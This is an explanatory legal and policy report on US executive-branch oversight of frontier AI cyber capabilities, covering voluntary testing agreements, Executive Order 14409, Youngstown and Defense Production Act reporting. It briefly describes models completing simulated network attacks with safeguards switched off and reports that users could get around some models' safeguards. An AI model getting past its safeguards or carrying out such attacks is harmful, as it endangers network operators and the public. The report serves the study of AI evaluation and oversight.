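# How the U.S. Executive Branch Can Oversee AI Cyber Capabilities Under Existing Law

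## What can a president do about AI without a new law?

A small number of private companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Congress has passed no law requiring these developers to show a model to the government before they sell it. Since 2023, the executive branch, meaning the president and the agencies the president directs, has still tried to find out what the models can do. It has had to rely on voluntary agreements with developers and on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as defense production and export control. This information is most urgently needed for cyber capability, which is a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, write code that exploits them, or carry out attacks on networks.

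### Cyber capability and the wish to see it early

Testers often measure cyber capability on a cyber range. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, builds its ranges as simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities. A model has to get from an initial foothold to the final target on its own. On December 1, 2026, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

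In April, the benchmark to beat had been a much easier range, which required a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon succeeded in two of ten. The models found their own way into Zero Energy, although it has stronger security controls and its builders planted no deliberate way in.

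The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the December test, so ordinary customers should not expect the same help from them. Simulated networks can also be easier to attack than real ones. The institute noted that its earlier ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Performance without safeguards is still the right measure for a government assessing the risk, because safeguards can fail and a rival's model may have weaker ones.

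Often only the developer has that figure before release. Ball and Frazier write in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that developers learn what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse can prepare, and that this gap is widening. Defenders need the time because repairs are slow. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that attackers with such a model could discover and exploit flaws far faster than anyone could patch them.

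Anthropic tried to give defenders some of that time by not making Mythos Preview generally available. It estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, but GPT-5.5 came close within weeks. Skeptics have cited this to argue that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, an argument that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines. But it also means that one company's restraint gave defenders very little time, which if anything strengthens the case for examining each new model before release, whoever makes it.

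### Testing, reporting and information sharing

When officials talk about overseeing these models, they may be asking for testing, reporting, or information sharing. Testing means running the model and watching what it does. In pre-release testing, the government, or someone acting for it, does this before the developer offers the model to customers. Reporting means that the developer discloses how it trained the model, how it protects the model's files from theft, and what its own tests found. Information sharing means getting findings to those who have to defend systems, from federal agencies to local water utilities.

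Reporting test results, government testing, and sharing results with those at risk can each happen without the others. A developer can report its own test results without giving officials access to the model. Officials can test a model and keep the result classified, so a rural hospital with vulnerable software learns nothing. Ball and Frazier favor a voluntary scheme in which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test models, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would help governments and businesses prepare for what CAISI finds.

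A statute that lets an agency demand records does not clearly let it demand a working model. An agency with either power may still need separate authority to share what it learns with a private company.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Officials must carry it out as far as the law allows, so a president can use one to change what agencies buy, what they study and which crimes prosecutors pursue first. An order does not by itself bind a private company. A company has to comply only if a statute gives the president or an agency power over it, or if it signs a contract that requires it to.

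A simple case is President Trump's order of September 29, 2026, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). People outside the government can still say "AI". Six companies also signed an accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies' commitments come from signing it, not from the order.

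Executive Order 14409, the June 2 order on AI and cybersecurity, works the same way, with more at stake. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) states that officials "shall" complete tasks by fixed deadlines, while developers "would be able to" give the government early access to their models. Developers can decline without breaking the law. A clause in the order also bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing.

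Agencies may still be able to pressure developers to take part. Arnold & Porter noted that the order doesn't say what happens to developers who stay out, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, goes further and calls the result a de facto licensing system. That may fairly describe how the arrangement feels to a developer, but a court could not enforce it as a legal duty.

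### Youngstown and the steel mills

The leading case on presidents who go beyond instructing their own officials arose from a steel dispute during the Korean War. In the spring of 1952, steelworkers were about to strike nationwide, which President Truman believed would endanger national defense. On April 8, he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize and run most of the industry. The order cited no specific statute, as Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress* recounts, and relied in general terms on the powers that the Constitution and laws give the president. Executive Order 14409 opens with nearly the same wording, which is unremarkable in an order that only assigns work to officials, but Truman used it to take over private mills.

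The companies sued and won in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), where a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, allowed presidents to take property under certain conditions, but the government conceded that it had not met them. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes.

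Courts still rely less on the majority opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. Jackson sorted presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress has done:

- Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, because it combines the president's own authority with everything Congress can delegate.
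- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives the office, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where president and Congress may share authority or nobody is sure who holds it.
- Congress has expressed or implied a contrary will. The president's power is then at its weakest, and consists of whatever the Constitution gives the president minus whatever it gives Congress over the subject.

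Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category, as the Robert H. Jackson Center's *Supreme Court Opinions* explains, and so found it invalid.

Suppose a president ordered a developer to hand over an unreleased model for testing. The president's legal authority would be strongest if a statute authorized the order, and any lawsuit would then mostly be about how to interpret that statute. Without a statute, the president would need some constitutional power over a domestic company's product. The Supreme Court rejected President Truman's argument that his role as commander in chief allowed him to seize steel mills during the Korean War.

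A developer might argue that the case belongs in the weakest category because Congress has not passed bills on mandatory testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists one such bill and a discussion draft on security testing. Bills that Congress has not acted on are much weaker evidence of what it wants than the proposal it rejected in 1947. In practice, then, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether an existing statute covers the demand.

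Commentators who have looked for such a statute mostly doubt that one exists. Ball and Frazier think it unlikely that a president can force developers into a review system. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a pre-2025 legal memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that existing powers could not support a complete regime for tracking and licensing AI hardware, training and release. That conclusion leaves room for narrower measures, and the memorandum covers eleven groups of them.

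### How an agency creates a duty

Even when a statute clearly applies, an agency usually needs to act on it. An agency usually makes a rule by publishing a proposal, taking public comments, and then issuing a final text that binds everyone it covers. It issues an order by applying a statute or an existing rule to a particular company and telling it what to do or stop doing. An official with a statutory power to investigate can subpoena documents or testimony, and can ask a court to compel an answer if the recipient refuses. An agency can also write a condition into a contract it offers, and the company takes on the duty by signing.

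The choice between a rule and an order matters because developers release new models every few months. A rule can cover every developer, but a model may be obsolete before the rule is finished. An order can be issued overnight but applies only to the developer it names.

### Events since 2023

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which relies on the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models report to the Commerce Department.
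- January 20, 2025: President Trump rescinds that order on the day he takes office.
- April 2026: Anthropic unveils Mythos Preview and limits it to selected organizations. Following negotiations with the White House, the federal government gets access too.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409. He had pulled an earlier draft on May 21, reportedly out of concern that it would hold American developers back against Chinese ones.
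- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department sends Anthropic a letter under the export-control rules, three days after the company released a successor model, Claude Mythos 5.
- August 3, 2026: A White House official confirms that the voluntary framework called for in the June order is complete. Staff go through it with companies the next day, but the White House does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. In mid-October it was still unpublished.

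The two June entries look hard to reconcile because the administration used a compulsory power against a single developer ten days after signing an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. In July, the Congressional Research Service listed "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities among the administration's other approaches.

A president can legally run a voluntary program and also use any compulsory powers Congress has granted. The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 covers only what the order's section on frontier models authorizes, and a later clause preserves the authority that statutes already give agencies.

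### The powers available

The Institute for Law & AI judged the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, funding conditions and consumer protection law to be the most promising sources of authority. Voluntary agreements and information-sharing law belong beside them, since neither testing nor defense depends wholly on compulsion. The Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them, constrain the use of all of these:

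- voluntary agreements, under which developers let CAISI and other agencies test their models
- the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president direct and survey industry for national defense
- export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA)
- the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency
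- procurement, where the government sets conditions as a customer
- the investigative powers of regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law
- information-sharing law, including a 2015 statute on the exchange of cyber-threat information

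## What do the voluntary testing agreements provide?

Developers voluntarily give the government access to frontier models in two ways. CAISI has testing agreements with five developers, the oldest from 2024. Executive Order 14409 added a separate framework in 2026 for models with strong cyber capabilities. The order left the decision about which models qualify to the National Security Agency (NSA), the military agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified networks.

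### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It reached its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Microsoft, and xAI joined on May 5, 2026.

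The agreements give testers more access than a paying customer would get. CAISI can examine a model before and after its public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see capabilities that the safeguards would normally block. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can take place on classified systems. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased models.

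If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer, but it cannot order a fix or delay a launch. The developer decides what to do, and NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements".

The agreements probably have little legal force. NIST called the 2024 ones memoranda of understanding, a form that parties often choose when they don't expect a court to enforce their promises. When it announced the 2026 agreements, it did not state their legal form or the terms for withdrawing. No statute requires developers to sign, so one that withdrew would at worst breach a contract, and CAISI has no regulatory power to demand its next model. Outsiders might not notice a withdrawal, because the earlier agreements made no provision for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

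### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The framework in the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is more specific about timing and covers only cyber capability. Section 3 gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.

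NIST is not on that list. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, on their section 3 work generally, but the order never mentions CAISI. CAISI, which had already run more than 40 evaluations, therefore has at most an advisory role in setting the threshold.

Developers cannot opt out of being assessed, though if one declines to cooperate, the NSA may have to wait until its model is released to run it. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the NSA can judge any model against its benchmark and need not tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that a company can neither see nor contest the test. The label creates no duty under the order, so its importance depends on what other agencies do with it. For example, an export-control official or a military buyer could treat it as a reason to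 act.

The voluntary part begins after that. Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses

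Under the order, the 30 days run up to the earlier release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and security firms on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1. The government's window would open no earlier than August 2 and close on September 1. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be doing what the order describes.

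The draft that Trump abandoned in May had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The 30 days sought in the signed order should be enough to measure a model's cyber capability, since GPT-6.2 Astra beat the British institute's hardest range in about five hours. It is a much tighter limit for repairing the software flaws that such a model might find. The Congressional Research Service lists too short a review, narrow criteria and developers who decline to take part as possible gaps in the scheme.

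The order makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These requirements matter to developers because, as the Congressional Research Service warns, a government store of sensitive model details could attract attackers. But if officials kept a model for 45 days or leaked its details, the developer could not sue under the order, because under Section 5 it creates no right enforceable against the United States. The developer would have to find another law to rely on.

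The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. This gives developers some reassurance, but it is weak because officials keep the powers they hold under other laws.

### The unpublished framework

An official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. More than two months later, Conner was still asking which models it covers, who may read it, and whether a participating developer can also share a model with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models, so a restriction on sharing could deprive both governments of a useful second assessment.

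The White House told developers that the program would not include open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and modify. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross promoted American open-source AI at a security conference the same day.

The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers or add safeguards to it later, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Early warning therefore matters more for open-weight models. The government can still test them after release without anyone's permission, as CAISI has done with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but by then attackers have them too.

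In August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told an audience, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy inside a government system, or getting a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the pre-release program was fully operating.

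The NSA uses these models as well as judging them. Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the agency has used a version of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, both to test the defenses of American military networks and to evaluate the model's ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. That experience should make the NSA good at recognizing a dangerous model. The agency also has its own interest in early access, because a flaw that a new model finds is useful for spying until someone fixes it. Since the framework is unpublished, developers and the operators of vulnerable systems have no public rule to hold the agency to and must trust it to put defense first.

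### CAISI's new name and its independence

CAISI might have been a counterweight, as a civilian body with a habit of publishing, but its position weakened over the same months. The most visible change was its name. By October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The timing suggests that Trump's September order, which requires agencies to use the term "super intelligence," prompted the change. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still don't use the term. The center's job stayed much the same, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems.

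Who directs the center's staff matters more. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

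In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Its story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two anonymous former officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. On either account, the center legally remains in the Commerce Department, but it has little protection there because it has no statute of its own. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

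The center is also small and has had trouble keeping a director. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman took over (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*). The Associated Press reported in November that the center still had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was its acting director.

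CAISI's test results have also stopped appearing. On May 1, it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. By June, the press had reported that officials had told it to stop publishing such findings. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios in a letter to let CAISI's research appear where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported giving the NSA a role but wanted CAISI to continue its own work as well. The center's public work has not stopped entirely, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for evaluating how far AI increases what people can do. But outsiders no longer see results for particular models, which are the part a hospital or a software company could use to work out what to prepare for.

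Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence. Others feared that officials might soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Both could be right. A voluntary scheme is especially vulnerable to pressure to soften findings, because a developer that suspects officials will use its test results politically can stop supplying models.

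### OpenAI's limited launch in June

The best-documented case of the government influencing a release came before the framework existed. OpenAI had intended to launch GPT-5.6 openly on June 26, 2026. Instead it began with what it called "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were, saying it was acting at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out this sequence and quotes the statements.

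The request went further than the order's text. Under the order, the government examines a model before trusted partners receive it, and section 3 doesn't describe a second wait before public release. OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6, and the company withheld it from everyone else for at least 12 days. The delay had a sensible purpose, since it gave partners time to find and repair weaknesses. But officials had not finished the framework, and no published standard specified what would end the delay.

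OpenAI also had the example of Anthropic, which had cut off all users after the Commerce Department used export-control rules against its newest models two weeks earlier.

### Is it still voluntary?

Ball and Frazier argued for voluntary review on May 5, a month before Trump signed the order. They doubted that the president could compel testing, but thought that self-interest would probably be enough to make developers agree to it. No company wants news reports that it skipped a federal test shortly before criminals used its model. Ball and Frazier imagine a release days before the November elections, after which losing candidates blame the model for attacks on election systems. Two or three weeks of testing before general release would be an easy way to avoid such blame, and might also prevent a stricter law.

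They also explain how test results could lead to help with cyber defense. CAISI would pass its findings to CISA, whose director would decide whether a significant cyber incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, the director could use the existing Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public bodies and private companies look for weaknesses and detect intruders. CISA would have to guard the developers' information closely, or the developers would stop cooperating.

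Part of this has held up, since three more developers signed with CAISI on the day the article appeared. But Ball and Frazier assumed that CAISI would base its conclusions on publicly disclosed, objective evaluations, and the administration chose a classified benchmark and an unpublished framework. That secrecy weakens the incentive they were counting on, because a developer has little reason to fear headlines about skipping a test if the public doesn't know who takes it.

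In the essay that recounts the GPT-5.6 launch, Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the program is no longer voluntary in any useful sense. Conner argues that the administration now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early, and decides when the public gets it. On this view, these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, and the action against Anthropic is the implicit threat behind them. A president with that much discretion could let one political party have a powerful model before an election and keep it from the other, or delay a company whose rival he favors.

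Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum have related worries. In the libertarian R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the institute's Adam Thierer warned about the treatment of politically unfavored companies. Heath (2026) objects in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

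The evidence for the threat is weaker than Conner suggests. One developer delayed one launch by a couple of weeks. The Commerce Department reportedly acted against Anthropic because users could get around its models' safeguards, not because the company had refused to join the program, which did not yet exist. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate. In September, the administration settled for an accord that *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes as a voluntary framework for self-regulation, and it has not said how it will check whether the companies comply. Both choices would be odd if the administration believed it already licenses the companies' products.

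Still, a developer may feel pressure to agree if it thinks the risk of retaliation is too high, even without proof, and any company would have considered that risk after June 12. In one respect OpenAI was worse off than an applicant for a real license, who can usually read the criteria and challenge a denial in court. "De facto licensing" seems a fair name for what happened to GPT-5.6, but outsiders can't judge whether it fits the framework as a whole while the terms and the list of participants are secret. Courts have a doctrine for deciding when informal government pressure becomes unlawful coercion, but a developer would have to be willing to sue.

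Conner's remedy is a new statute giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. The statute would openly state the government's power over a release, which the present arrangement leaves implicit.

### Models that developers keep for themselves

Even a developer that cooperates fully with the framework may have a powerful model that the government never sees. The framework counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, so the period never starts if the developer plans no such release.

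The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls this the undisclosed-models loophole. Its paper *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. Some of the delay is ordinary engineering, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and making it cheaper to run. In the meantime, the company's staff use the model for their own research. A foreign government that stole it would gain cyber capabilities that American defenders had not had a chance to study. The institute adds that officials have no visibility into some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

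The gap looks more serious now than it did in the summer. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If the companies do this, the models that seem most dangerous to their developers will be the least likely to reach the stage at which the government examines them under the framework.

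The existing arrangements partly close the gap. CAISI has tested unreleased models under its agreements, and the order allows a developer to ask about a model still under development. But in both cases the developer has to come forward, and the America First Policy Institute notes that the order leaves unclear whether asking about a model means letting the government test it.

The institute suggests reading the framework more broadly, so that officials would get access to a model at any stage of development as soon as it matched or beat the best one already available inside the company. Officials could adopt that reading without a new law, but developers would have to agree to it. Under the institute's other two proposals, which can go further, the president could require top companies to submit such models to the government, or could have them report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their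 internal models' test scores, computing power and security weaknesses.

A president would need statutory authority to make either of those compulsory, and the institute doesn't cite any. The reporting duty would be easier to impose because the Defense Production Act already lets the government collect information from private companies.

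## Can the Defense Production Act compel reports or testing?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is probably the best basis in existing law for requiring an AI developer to report what its models can do, and the Commerce Department used it for that in 2024. It is a much weaker basis for requiring a developer to run new tests or hand over a model. The DPA will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again.

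Congress passed the Defense Production Act of 1950 during the Korean War to let the president steer private industry toward military needs. Three of its original seven titles remain in force. Title I lets the president put some orders ahead of others and direct where resources go. Title III funds new production capacity, and the government could attach reporting conditions to the money. Title VII contains general provisions, including section 705, which lets the president collect information.

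### Who must answer, and what the government can ask

Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A "person" can be an individual, a company, or a state or local government. The government could therefore question a developer, the cloud provider that rents it chips, or an outside firm that tested its model, even if the one questioned has no federal contract. It can require written reports, tell a company what records to keep, inspect its records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a 2012 executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it mainly to survey industries that matter to defense.

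Section 705 does not depend on a sale or release, so it fits a developer's internal models better than the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 does. BIS could ask about a model that will never leave the company, and could do so every month, as the America First Policy Institute has proposed.

The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act. Congress specified that the power includes gathering information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defense. Without that addition, it might cover little more than checking whether companies obey DPA orders. Congress also defined national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, which can be "physical or cyber-based". The president can use this power without declaring an emergency.

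### Safeguards and penalties

Section 705 requires the president to issue regulations that allow an inquiry only after a competent official has defined its scope and purpose and the government has made sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data.

The second condition could matter more for AI than for most industries, because CAISI and the NSA test some of the same models. If CAISI had just measured a model's cyber capability, the developer could ask why BIS needed to inquire too. BIS would have a good answer if its questions covered something CAISI's tests don't, such as how the developer protects the model's files from theft, but a weaker one if it wanted the same scores.

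If a developer asks for confidential treatment of information it provides under the Defense Production Act, officials may not publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Executive Order 14409 also promises confidentiality, but without such a penalty.

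The same rule could delay a warning. If a developer's report showed that its new model could break into software that hundreds of hospitals use, CISA could not circulate the report without the developer's consent or a presidential determination. Otherwise, it would have to write a warning that revealed nothing confidential. The section also leaves unclear whether BIS "discloses" a report by passing it to another agency.

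A company that willfully refuses to answer faces the same penalties as an official who leaks. A $10,000 fine is unlikely to deter a business that spends billions of dollars on computing, but the threat of prison might concern its executives. The government can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Section 707 shields a company from damages for obeying a DPA rule or order, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A developer could rely on this protection if complying meant breaking a promise of secrecy to a business partner.

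### The 2023 order and the January 2024 surveys

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied the DPA to AI. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined these models by the dangers they could pose, such as automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. A model qualified even if it had safeguards meant to stop users from doing this.

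The order set a temporary threshold based on computing power because officials had not yet settled on a way to measure such dangers. It covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Companies above the threshold had to report how they trained the model, who held its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get harmful behavior out of a model. Until NIST issued guidance on these tests, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already conducted on certain dangers, including the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits.

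The order did not name the section of the DPA it relied on. The Institute for Law & AI infers that it was section 705, partly because the order used that section's language about information, reports and records. That inference is consistent with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's description, on January 26, 2024, of a survey under the Act that required companies to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model and to share the safety results. Three days later, the department announced on social media that it was requiring the reports.

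The Institute found in July 2024 that the department had published no further details of the requirements, so outsiders could not judge whether the surveys had turned up anything alarming. No company had sued by then. The surveys show that the executive branch was willing to use section 705 on AI developers, but they led to no court ruling on whether this was legal.

### The quarterly reports that BIS proposed

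On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reporting permanent. Every quarter, American companies would have had to tell BIS if they had carried out either of two activities or planned to do so within six months:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or possessing a computing cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical top speed of more than 10^20 operations per second

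A cluster of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical top speed. The training run would take longer in practice because chips are idle much of the time while data reaches them. BIS would have learned from the cluster test who could train a very large model, even if they had not started.

A company that reported one of these activities would have received a list of questions and had 30 days to answer them. The questions covered the same matters as the 2023 order: training plans, security, control of the weights, and the results of red-team tests, including what the company had done about any problems it found. BIS could also have asked about other risks to safety, reliability or national security. It expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

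The six-month forecast was sensible because a quarterly report covering only past activity could easily arrive too late. Anthropic, for example, followed Mythos Preview with a successor in about two months. But the proposal gave BIS no power to delay a launch, so a developer could report a training run, answer every question on time, and release the model before BIS had assessed it.

BIS took comments until October 11, 2024, and never issued a final rule. President Trump's rescission of the 2023 order ended the instruction to collect the reports but left the power to collect them, which comes from the statute. Subject to the Paperwork Reduction Act, BIS could send developers new questions under its existing general regulations for industrial surveys without reviving the 2024 proposal.

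### Why computing power is now a poor trigger

The number of operations in a training run is fairly easy to estimate. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters, or weights, for any given token, and only these active parameters count. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to process the token and about four more to adjust the parameters to improve the model. The usual estimate is therefore six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens.

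Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

That estimate is 60% of the proposed threshold. The developer would need to use more than 83 trillion tokens before this model crossed it. The estimate leaves out later training, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, and enough of this training could push the total over the threshold. Even so, a very large and expensive model could stay outside the rule.

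Leading models apparently do fall below the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If BIS had finalized its proposal, Anthropic might not have had to report those models, regardless of their hacking ability, unless its computing clusters brought the company under the rule. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high, so officials would be unwise to rely on them to decide which companies to question.

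BIS could lower the threshold to 10^25. This would cover the model in the example, but also many that pose little danger, and BIS would have to lower the threshold again as developers found more efficient ways to train. Compute still has one advantage as a trigger, since a developer can calculate it before training starts, while nobody can be sure of a model's cyber capability until the model exists.

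### Could BIS use a capability trigger?

Section 705 does not require BIS to use a computing threshold. A trigger based on cyber capability would arguably fit the statute better, because it would select the models that matter most to national defense. The 2023 order also treated computing power as a stopgap until officials defined better technical conditions.

Developers need to know when they have to report, but the NSA keeps the threshold for a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409 classified. Section 705 punishes only willful failures, and a developer can hardly fail willfully if it has no way of knowing that its model is above the threshold. A regulation that simply required reports on "any model above the classified threshold" would be close to unenforceable, and a court might well find that it failed to give fair notice.

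BIS could avoid this by notifying a developer in writing that a particular model is covered and then setting a deadline for answering questions. That would work for a model the government has already tested, but it would not help much with an unknown one, because officials would need to learn about the capability before they could demand information about it.

BIS could solve more of the problem by publishing a trigger that required a report within days of any test in which a model completed a simulated attack on a company network, such as the 32-step exercise that Mythos Preview finished in April. Developers would know what the rule meant, and the government could keep its own more advanced tests secret. But a developer could avoid reporting by not running the test. BIS would do better to ask every developer above some modest level of spending or computing power which cyber tests it had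 run. Developers that had run none would have to say so, and BIS could question those with strong results more closely.

Such a rule would probably be lawful, as long as BIS explained how the answers would help it assess American industry. It would be easier to defend than a compute threshold that BIS knew missed many of the most capable models.

### Does AI safety fall within the Act's purpose?

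Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists who opposed the 2023 order questioned whether the DPA allowed its reporting requirement at all. They argued that the Act exists to increase production, and that the order used it to restrict a technology. They also argued that AI was not a national emergency.

The Institute for Law & AI finds both arguments legally dubious. Section 705 does not require an emergency. The Institute also considers safety testing part of producing a sophisticated product, and notes that BIS has used the survey power to examine security before. In 2018, BIS studied the supply chain of the C-17, a military transport aircraft, and devoted more than ten pages of its report to spending on physical security and cybersecurity.

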